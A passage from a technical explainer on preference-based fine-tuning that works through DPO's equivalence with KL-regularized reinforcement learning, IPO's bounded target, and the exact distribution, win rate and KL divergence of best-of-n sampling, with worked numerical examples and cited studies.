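Rafailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route. They show that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy through the log-ratio formula. Fitting a policy instead of a reward therefore excludes no pattern of rewards. (A real network can represent only some policies, which is a separate source of error.)

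In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the result on a problem small enough that the target distribution was known. They drew pairs of numbers from four simple generators, labelled them with a Bradley–Terry model and trained each generator with a variant of DPO that estimates probabilities from samples, because such generators don't provide them directly. All four ended at a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the reward-tilted distribution. The test shows that the optimum is reachable in one dimension with plentiful data and correct labels, but none of these conditions hold for language models.

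### The three responses again

For A, B and C the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, raters prefer B to A with probability 0.731, C to A with probability 0.881 and C to B with probability 0.731. The log-odds are 1, 2 and 1. At β = 1, the best policy must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\,e^{1} \approx 1.631, \qquad \frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5}\,e^{2} \approx 2.956$$

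Dividing 1, 1.631 and 2.956 by their sum gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same as before. The third comparison adds no information but is consistent with the others, since 0.529/0.292 equals $(0.2/0.3)\,e$. We found this policy from the preference probabilities, without using the rewards or $Z$.

The next table gives the average DPO loss of the four policies from the earlier example, if raters compare each pair equally often.

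| Policy | Penalized reward | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Always C | 0.391 | infinite |
| Coin flip | 0.968 | 0.566 |
| Reward-tilted | 1.027 | 0.510 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.510 rather than zero because raters don't always agree. The two objectives have the same best policy but score other policies differently. For example, always answering C gives a poor but finite penalized reward and an infinite DPO loss. The loss is infinite because this policy implies that nobody would ever prefer A to C, whereas 12% of labels favour A.

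### What "the same reward" means

KL-regularized reinforcement learning optimizes whatever reward model the developer supplies, while DPO fits the policy directly to the preference labels. The two have the same optimum only if, for every prompt, the differences between responses' scores under the reward model equal the differences between the implicit rewards that best fit the labels.

With unlimited labels and an unrestricted reward model, this condition holds because both methods minimize the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the methods agree even when the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model and DPO still search the same set of reward differences, so they find the same best fit to the same data, but that fit is no longer the reward behind the labels.

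*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for the Bradley–Terry model. For any three responses, the test adds the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. Preferences fit the model if and only if this sum is always zero. In the example, the log-odds of C over B, B over A and A over C give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If raters instead preferred C to A with probability 0.95, the sum would be about −0.94, and no set of rewards could reproduce all three preferences. With equally frequent comparisons, the best fit predicts probabilities of 0.77 for both C over B and B over A, and 0.91 for C over A, and a larger network would not improve on this.

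Pooling people with different tastes can produce worse cases. If three groups of equal size rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model then both return the reference policy, as they would if raters had no preferences.

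In practice, the reward differences rarely match exactly. The reward model is usually a different network from the policy, and developers may train it on other data or stop its training earlier. Two possible discrepancies are easy to analyse: a constant added to every reward for a prompt, and a change in the scale of the rewards.

The constant changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among all the rewards that differ by a constant, the implicit reward is the one for which $Z = 1$. In the example, it is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C, which is the original reward minus $\ln Z$. A bonus for each token would change the preference probabilities and the optimal policy, because it changes the differences in reward between responses of different lengths.

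A constant can still affect how reinforcement learning reaches the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues observe that policy-gradient updates can be very noisy, and training can become unstable, without a suitable baseline to subtract from the reward. Developers usually train a second network to estimate the baseline or use the reward of a human-written answer, but DPO doesn't need a baseline.

Rescaling the reward changes the optimum. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the unit of reward, so a difference of one means preference odds of about 2.7 to 1. If a developer halves every score from the reward model and keeps β = 1, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning becomes the one for β = 2 with the original scores, which gives C a probability of 0.353 instead of 0.529. Halving β as well restores the match with DPO. In DPO, the labels determine the best margin and β determines how far the probabilities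 must move to reach it, so halving β doubles the required difference in log ratios.

### When one response always wins

The proof required finite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider the case where raters always prefer one response to another. The log-odds are then infinite, so Bradley–Terry requires an infinite difference in reward. The loss $-\ln \sigma(d)$ keeps falling as the margin $d$ grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. In the limit, the losing response has probability zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference.

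This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer one response and five of them label the pair, all five agree about a third of the time. Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so every observed preference is 0 or 1. An unrestricted policy trained on such data would give the rejected responses no probability, even where nearly half of people would have chosen them.

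Reinforcement learning would have the same problem with a perfectly fitted reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite so that the penalty can balance them. DPO has the same objective but trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

A developer may want the policy to give no probability to a response that everyone rejects. But unanimity measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. Everyone might prefer a text without a typo to the same text with one, though the second is still usable. The log-odds also exaggerate differences near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 units of reward, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

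The claim that β has no effect is true in the limit but too strong for actual training. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one of them always wins. At β = 1, a margin of 5 reduces the loser's probability to 0.7%. At β = 10, the same margin leaves it at 38%, and reaching 0.7% would take a margin of 50. The gradient at that margin is about $10^{-22}$, so training would effectively stop long before reaching it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting.

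Liu, Liu and Cohan also showed that β matters in real systems. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 preference pairs and kept the versions with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
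| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

A modest reduction in β can turn the best Tulu model into one that is worse than it was before training. These rows would look alike if the penalty no longer constrained the model, so it still does, but the constraint is fragile at low values of β.

### IPO and its different target

To keep the reward finite, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO). They first define a family of objectives that maximize some increasing function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the optimum is the one shared by DPO and reinforcement learning. IPO uses the probability itself. The reward of a response becomes the probability that a rater prefers it to a random response from the policy that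 supplied the data, here written $\mu$:

$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu)}{\beta}\right)$$

IPO's target is still a reward-tilted distribution, but for a different reward. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, tilting can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If one of two equally likely responses always wins, their rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. At β = 1, IPO's target then gives the winner a probability of 0.62, while DPO's gives it 1. The limit loosens as β shrinks, and at β = 0.1 the winner's probability under IPO is 0.993.

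For A, B and C, with $\mu$ equal to the reference policy, the IPO rewards are about 0.355, 0.569 and 0.760. At β = 1 they produce probabilities of 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, much closer to the reference than DPO's. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the rewards, since at β = 0.2 the IPO target is 0.173, 0.303 and 0.524, almost the same as DPO's at β = 1. The two targets differ fundamentally only when preferences are close to certain.

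Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, write the training loss as

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Each label pulls the difference in log ratios toward $1/(2\beta)$ in favour of the chosen response, and the loss rises again if the difference exceeds this value. When raters disagree, their labels pull in opposite directions. With only two responses and an 80–20 split, the best difference is $0.8/(2\beta) - 0.2/(2\beta)$, or $0.3/\beta$. With more responses, the least-squares fit gives exactly the target above if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\mu$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique if $\mu$ and the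 reference policy can produce the same responses.

IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, so it remains well defined when preferences form a cycle, but its target depends on the distribution the dataset's responses were sampled from. If most of those responses are terrible, two good responses will both beat nearly all of them, and their rewards will be almost equal even if people clearly prefer one to the other. Under the conditions of the proof, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on that distribution.

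### Later answers

A bounded target on the compared pairs does not control the policy elsewhere. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on unrelated preference data with either DPO or IPO lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Adding a separate term to keep the model near the reference made the drops smaller. This supports the view that the penalty is weak in DPO, but suggests that deterministic preferences are only one cause.

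*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds that DPO overfits the reward unless β is large, and that a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference. It proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a response becomes far more likely than it was under the reference. The method works with a smaller β, but it changes the optimum, as IPO does. A third line of work trains without a fixed dataset. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, which treats learning from preferences as a game between policies.

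Wills and colleagues (2026) confirm the original point, since the best predictor is infinite wherever a preference is certain. Their main results assume that it is finite. They also study models with clipped scores, whose reward differences stay finite whatever the labels. Clipping protects the policy much as an underfitted reward model does by accident in reinforcement learning, except that the developer chooses the limit. It doesn't help when preferences violate Bradley–Terry in other ways. For those cases, Wills and colleagues prove that more capacity can remove the network's approximation error but doesn't change the error from the preference model.

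## The exact distribution of best-of-n samples

Best-of-n sampling has no training objective, but elementary probability shows that it solves the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning and DPO. Its outputs follow a reward-tilted distribution with β equal to 1/(n − 1), where the reward is the logarithm of the response's reward quantile rather than the reward model's score. The quantile is the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than that response.

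### The density when draws never tie

Suppose that rewards are continuous, so that two draws never have the same score, and let $u(y)$ be the reward quantile of a response $y$. A response from the reference policy is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the responses lie in the bottom tenth by definition, and so on. A single draw therefore has a quantile of at most $t$ with probability $t$. The best of $n$ independent draws has a quantile of at most $t$ only if all of them do, which has probability $t^n$. The derivative of $t^n$ is $n t^{n-1}$, while the corresponding density for a single draw is 1 everywhere. Selection depends only on the score, so it changes the probability of every response at a given quantile by the same factor:

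$$\pi_n(y) = n\,u(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Best-of-4 makes the best responses four times as likely as they are in a single sample. The factor is 2.9 at a quantile of 0.9, 0.5 at the median, and 0.004 at a quantile of 0.1. It equals 1 at a quantile of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for best-of-100. Best-of-n returns a response from the bottom half with probability $0.5^n$, which is about 6% for best-of-4 and one in 65,536 for best-of-16.

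Best-of-n sampling raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of $n$. It can only return a response that it drew, and the chance of drawing a given response at least once is at most $n$ times its reference probability. If the reference policy gives a response with probability one in a billion, best-of-100 gives it with probability at most one in ten million, however high its score. The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning has no such limit, and with a small enough β it can give that same response almost every time if its score is the highest.

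### The formula for discrete responses

Real responses are discrete, and the same one can appear more than once among the $n$ draws. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution for this case, assuming that no two different responses have the same reward. Let $u^-(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score strictly lower than $y$. Then $u^-(y) = u(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.

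All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $u(y)^n$, and all of them score strictly lower with probability $u^-(y)^n$. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all the draws score no higher and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

$$\pi_n(y) = u(y)^n - u^-(y)^n$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the result in this form. Factoring the difference of powers gives the version in BOND, which looks more like the continuous formula:

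$$\pi_n(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; u(y)^{n-1}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{u^-(y)}{u(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The sum is a correction term that replaces the factor $n$. Its $i$-th term covers the case where draw $i$ is the first to produce $y$. The draws before it must all score lower, and the draws after it may score lower or produce $y$ again. If $y$ is so rare that it would hardly ever appear twice, $u^-$ and $u$ are nearly equal, and the sum is close to $n$. For a response at quantile 0.9 with a reference probability of one in a million, the sum for best-of-16 is within 0.001 of 16. For the worst response, $u^-$ is zero and the sum is 1, because best-of-n returns that response only if all $n$ draws produce it.

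In the running example, best-of-3 gives A with probability $0.5^3$, B with probability $0.8^3 - 0.5^3$ and C with probability $1 - 0.8^3$.

| Response | Reference | Reward quantile | Correction term | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.8 | 2.016 | 0.387 |
| C | 0.200 | 1.0 | 2.440 | 0.488 |

Repeated draws are common with only three responses, so the correction matters a lot here. If we used the continuous factor of 3 for every response, the three probabilities would sum to 1.55.

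When different responses have the same score, the distribution depends on how the system breaks ties. If it chooses at random among the tied draws, the formula gives the total probability of all responses with that score, and those responses keep their proportions from the reference policy, as they do in the reward-tilted distribution. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time. Best-of-16 then answers correctly 97% of the time.

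### The equivalent KL-regularized problem

Since $u^{n-1}$ equals $\exp((n-1)\ln u)$, the continuous density already has the form of a tilted distribution:

$$\pi_n(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln u(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{n-1}, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{n}$$

The proof for reinforcement learning applies to any reward with a finite $Z$. For $n \ge 2$, best-of-n is therefore the only policy that maximizes

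$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln u(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For discrete responses, the equivalence is exact if the reward includes the correction term:

$$r_n(y) = \ln u(y) + \frac{1}{n-1} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{u^-(y)}{u(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The added part lies between 0 and $(\ln n)/(n-1)$, which is 0.69 for best-of-2 and 0.05 for best-of-100. If every plausible response is rare, the added part is nearly the same for all of them, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum. The best-of-3 rewards for A, B and C are −0.693, 0.127 and 0.446, so with β = 1/2 the factors exp(reward/β) are 0.25, 1.29 and 2.44. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives the best-of-3 column of the table without normalizing, because $Z$ is 1.

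Every policy is optimal for some reward, but this reward is unusually simple. In the continuous case, $n$ affects only β and not the reward, so drawing more samples is equivalent to optimizing the same reward with a weaker KL penalty. Going from 11 samples to 21 halves β from 0.1 to 0.05.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, with continuous rewards, the reward model's own score gives the same distribution only if that score is itself a log quantile, up to scaling and an added constant.

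The equivalence can also be used to train a model to imitate best-of-n while generating only one response per prompt. By the shortfall identity, a policy's KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution is $n-1$ times its shortfall on the log-quantile objective, so maximizing that objective with reinforcement learning moves the policy toward best-of-n. Sessa and colleagues combine such updates with supervised training on best-of-n samples. They estimate a response's quantile by drawing other responses to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. In summarization tests, they used 16 draws per prompt and left out the correction term, which they found made little difference. Sixteen draws can measure a quantile only in steps of 1/16, which is too coarse to distinguish a response at quantile 0.95 from one at 0.99, and that difference matters a lot for best-of-100.

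Sessa and colleagues avoid the need for such precision by training in rounds. Applying best-of-$n$ to a policy that already follows the best-of-$n$ distribution gives best-of-$n^2$, because raising $t^n$ to the power $n$ gives $t^{n^2}$. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore give best-of-1,024, if each round is exact. Google DeepMind used a version of this method to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

### Rank instead of size

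A response's quantile depends only on which responses score lower, so any change to the reward that preserves the order leaves best-of-n unchanged. The reinforcement learning optimum depends on the differences between rewards, so at a fixed β it changes whenever those differences change. The table compares the two for A, B and C.

| Rewards of A, B, C | RL optimum at β = 1 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
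| 0, 1, 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.496, 0.301, 0.203 | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 |
| 0, 1, 20 | C over 0.999 | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 |

Doubling β undoes a doubling of the rewards, but no value of β can undo the change in the last row, because that change widens one gap and leaves the other the same.

Whether this invariance is desirable depends on what the scores mean. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that preference judgements reveal only the order of responses, so a method shouldn't depend on the size of the gaps. Their argument assumes that people always prefer the response with the higher reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often raters disagree does reveal the size of the gaps. Best-of-n discards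 this information, treating a pair that splits raters 51 to 49 the same as one that splits them 99 to 1. Gui and colleagues accept that ranks are the wrong basis when rewards have an absolute scale and a large win should count for more than a small one.

Best-of-n also changes the policy just as much on prompts where the choice of response hardly matters. In the third row, the rewards are nearly equal, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, but best-of-3 still cuts the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.125.

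Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to hack than an ordinary one, because increasing transformations of the original reward don't change it and because of the shape of the logarithm. Moving from the bottom 1% to the bottom 2% raises the log-quantile reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top, so it mostly discourages bad responses. The conjecture is plausible for errors in the size of the original rewards. With the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, the penalized objective has no maximum, but best-of-n still has a well-defined distribution and can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely.

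Errors of rank, however, do change the best-of-n distribution. If the reward model mistakenly scores B slightly above C, best-of-3 gives B with probability 0.657 and C with probability 0.218, however small the error. A small error of this kind would hardly change the policy from reinforcement learning at β = 1. A larger $n$ also increases the differences in boost among the top-ranked responses. Under best-of-100, a response at quantile 0.99 gets only 37% of the boost that the best response gets, so an overrated response that reaches the top displaces responses that are nearly as good.

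### Win rate

The win rate is the probability that a steered response scores at least as high as a fresh response from the reference policy. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, it follows from a symmetry argument. Take the $n$ draws and the fresh response together. All $n+1$ come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n loses only if the fresh response is the best of them, which has probability $1/(n+1)$, and its win rate is therefore

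$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The density gives the same answer. A response at quantile $u$ beats a fresh response with probability $u$, and the average of $u$ under the best-of-n density is $\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = n/(n+1)$.

With discrete responses, the steered response and the fresh one can be identical, so the win rate depends on how we count ties. Gui and colleagues show that it is at least $n/(n+1)$ if a tie counts as a win. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and show that the win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$. For best-of-3 on A, B and C, where the formula gives 0.75, the win rate is 0.860 by the first convention and 0.722 by the second. The reference policy compared with itself scores 0.69 by the first and 0.5 by the second, so a high win rate on a prompt with few possible answers may reflect ties more than steering.

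### KL divergence from the reference policy

For continuous rewards, the log ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. Integration by parts shows that $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under the best-of-n density. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Like the win rate, this value doesn't depend on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. The table gives both, along with the equivalent β and the actual KL divergence for A, B and C.

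| n | β | Win rate | KL by the formula (nats) | KL for A, B and C (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.560 |
| 16 | 0.067 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.470 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 3.615 | 1.609 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.909 | 1.609 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly 2.3 nats of divergence, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference policy at any practical $n$. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per answer.

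The last column is lower than the formula's value in every row. For best-of-3, the actual divergence is 0.361 nats, while the formula gives 0.432. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. On the scale of reward quantiles, a response with reference probability $p$ occupies an interval of length $p$. The formula treats every point in this interval as a separate outcome and counts the rise in the best-of-n density across the interval as part of the divergence. But every point in the interval gives the same response, so this rise doesn't affect the model's output. Merging outcomes can reduce a KL divergence but never increase it.

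The formula's error is small when the same response is unlikely to be drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy coincide, which is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the $n$ draws. If no response has a reference probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so the formula is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is much smaller than 1. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is below 0.0005 nats, but the bound for best-of-1,000 is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be of much use. Responses of several hundred tokens usually have far lower probabilities, and Gui and colleagues regard the error as negligible in practice.

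On prompts with short or predictable answers, the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. In the example with answers A, B and C, the true divergence can't exceed 1.609 nats, the value for always answering C, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four hand-picked prompts, using the log probability of the response as the reward. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high even at $n$ around 20. Rewarding shorter responses instead gave a similar pattern.

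They propose an estimate that uses the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that best-of-n returns. With $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$, the probability that none of $n$ draws would produce that response, the estimate is

$$q\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $q$ is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the old formula. When $n\varepsilon$ is large, $q$ is close to 0 and the estimate approaches $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the limit for a policy that always gives the same response. For best-of-16 on A, B and C, the estimate averages 1.485 nats, while the true value is 1.470 and the old formula gives 1.835. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the old formula. They also conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence, which held in tens of thousands of random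 numerical tests.

Published comparisons often plot reward or win rate against KL divergence. A plot that uses the formula may overstate how far best-of-n is from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true trade-off for best-of-n is therefore at least as good as the plotted one.

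## How close best-of-n comes to the reward-tilted distribution

Best-of-n tilts the reference policy by the log quantile of the reward, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO tilt it by the reward itself. The resulting policies can still be very similar. If rewards are roughly normally distributed and both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, best-of-n is less than one nat from the reward tilt for any n up to 1,000. If a few responses have extreme rewards, the two policies can be almost completely different.

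### Long responses with independent tokens

Yang and colleagues compare the two policies in a simplified model of text. The reference policy draws every token independently from the same distribution, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, which are bounded. Each response has $m$ tokens, and best-of-n draws $n = \exp(m\delta)$ responses. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is then at most $\ln n = m\delta$, so they compare best-of-n with the reward-tilted policy whose divergence is $m\delta$.

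Suppose that half of the reference policy's tokens are good and that the reward counts the good ones. A coin that lands heads 72% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from a fair coin, so a long response of $m$ tokens has a probability of roughly $\exp(-0.1m)$ of containing 72% good tokens. Among $n = \exp(0.1m)$ draws, we therefore expect about one such response and hardly any that are much better. The optimal policy with a KL budget of 0.1 nats per token makes each token good with probability 0.72, so both methods produce about the same share of good tokens. For 100 tokens, $n$ is 22,026, and the best response has about 70 good tokens on average, compared with 72 for the optimal policy.

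In general, Yang and colleagues prove that the token frequencies in the best response approach those of the optimal policy, so the rewards per token converge too. By their lemma on hard limits, a policy within the KL budget is no further from the optimum than its reward gap divided by β, so the divergence per token vanishes as well:

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi^*) = 0$$

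The divergence vanishes only when divided by $m$. Under the optimal policy, the total reward is a sum of independent terms, so its spread is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. The reward of the best of $n$ draws has a much smaller spread, which doesn't grow with $m$. The total divergence therefore grows slowly, by about 0.35 nats each time the length doubles.

Another difference is that the optimal policy in this model still draws its tokens independently, while best-of-n doesn't. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token responses and three possible tokens, the best of which has a reference probability of 0.2. Under best-of-2, each position holds the best token 33.4% of the time. If the tokens were independent, both positions would hold it 11.2% of the time, but under best-of-2 they do so only 7.8% of the time.

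Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must be a sum of local scores, such as penalties for repeating a word. They write the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution as its divergence from the reference policy, minus its expected reward divided by β, plus $\ln Z$. When divided by $m$, the three terms approach $\delta$, $s/\beta$ and $\ln\lambda$, where $s$ is the optimal reward per token and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β). They prove that $\delta - s/\beta + \ln\lambda = 0$, so the divergence per token again approaches zero.

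A language model with a limited context is in principle a Markov chain. But it has vastly more states than a response could visit, so a limit for infinitely long text may be a poor approximation for a response of several hundred tokens. Reward models also score whole responses, and a sum of local scores can't represent how one false statement can ruin an otherwise good answer.

### The gap at practical sample sizes

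In both theorems, $n$ grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 500 tokens would require about $5 \times 10^{21}$ draws. Best-of-100 allows only 0.009 nats per token at that length, which raises the share of good tokens in the coin example from 50% to about 56%.

If $n$ stays fixed while the responses get longer, the total reward in the simplified model approaches a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. The total divergence then approaches a positive number that depends only on $n$. When rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$, leaves the standard deviation unchanged and produces a distribution with a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference policy. The table uses the $\beta$ at which the tilted distribution and best-of-n have the same divergence from the reference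 policy, and gives rewards in standard deviations above the reference average.

| n | Reward, best-of-n | Reward, tilt | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, tilt | KL of best-of-n from tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.67 |

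Best-of-n achieves between 91% and 94% of the greatest possible gain in reward at its KL divergence. This is close enough to explain why it competes well with reinforcement learning on plots of reward against divergence.

The last column averages the log ratio over responses from best-of-n. Averaging over responses from the tilt instead gives about 7 nats for n = 1,000, because the tilt regularly produces responses that best-of-1,000 almost never returns. For example, 7.5% of the tilt's responses score less than two standard deviations above the reference average. The probability that best-of-1,000 returns such a response is about one in ten billion, since all 1,000 draws would have to score that low.

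Yang and colleagues conjecture that, for long responses, unusual rewards become rare at the same exponential rate under both policies. A bound in Balasundaram and Rameshwar's proof implies that this is false for low rewards. The probability that best-of-n's reward per token falls at least a fixed amount below its typical value is at most about $\exp(-e^{\gamma m})$ for some positive $\gamma$, where $m$ is the response length. Under the tilted distribution, the corresponding probability shrinks only exponentially in $m$.

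### When the match is exact

For single outcomes with continuous rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar determine exactly when the two policies coincide. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score at most $r$. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with reward $r$ by $n F(r)^{n-1}$, while the tilt multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Setting these equal and solving for $F$ gives a shifted exponential:

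$$F(r) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } r \le b$$

The rewards must therefore have a maximum, $b$, and each reward's distance below it must follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta(n-1)$. Most responses score fairly near the maximum, with a long tail of much lower scores.

Their example is a reference policy that draws a number $y$ uniformly between 0 and 1, with the reward $r(y) = b + \beta(n-1)\ln y$. The tilt's unnormalized weight is

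$$\exp(r(y)/\beta) = e^{b/\beta}\, y^{n-1}$$

The density must integrate to one, so it is $n y^{n-1}$, which is the density of the largest of $n$ uniform draws.

If the reference policy instead chooses among $d$ equally likely numbers, the match is only approximate. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reward-tilted distribution is about $\frac{n}{8(n-2)d^2}$ for $n \ge 4$ and large $d$. With $n = 10$ and $d = 100$, the divergence is less than 0.00002 nats.

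The shape of the reward distribution may also explain a result from Yang and colleagues, who compared the two policies for random reference distributions and random rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, best-of-n was within 0.01 nats of the tilt for every $n$ up to 1,000, a far smaller divergence than for normal rewards. With fewer than 10 outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a random probability. If the probabilities were generated by drawing uniform numbers and dividing them by their sum, which is a simple method, the reward is the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant. That is almost exactly the case where the policies coincide. Real rewards needn't have this shape. For example, the Starling 7B scores that Kwa and colleagues sampled were roughly normal, with some skew toward low scores.

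The exact condition assumes that rewards never tie. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, best-of-n matches a reward-tilted distribution exactly for every $n$, because both methods preserve the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward. But the matching β varies with the reference policy's accuracy on the prompt. Best-of-16 corresponds to β = 0.20 if the reference policy is right 20% of the time, and to β = 0.34 if it is right 2% of the time.

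### The best win rate for a given divergence

Gui and colleagues compare best-of-n with the policy that has the highest win rate at the same KL divergence. The win rate is the expected reward quantile $u$, so maximizing it with a KL penalty is the usual problem with $u$ as the reward. The solution multiplies each response's probability by

$$\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c - 1}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

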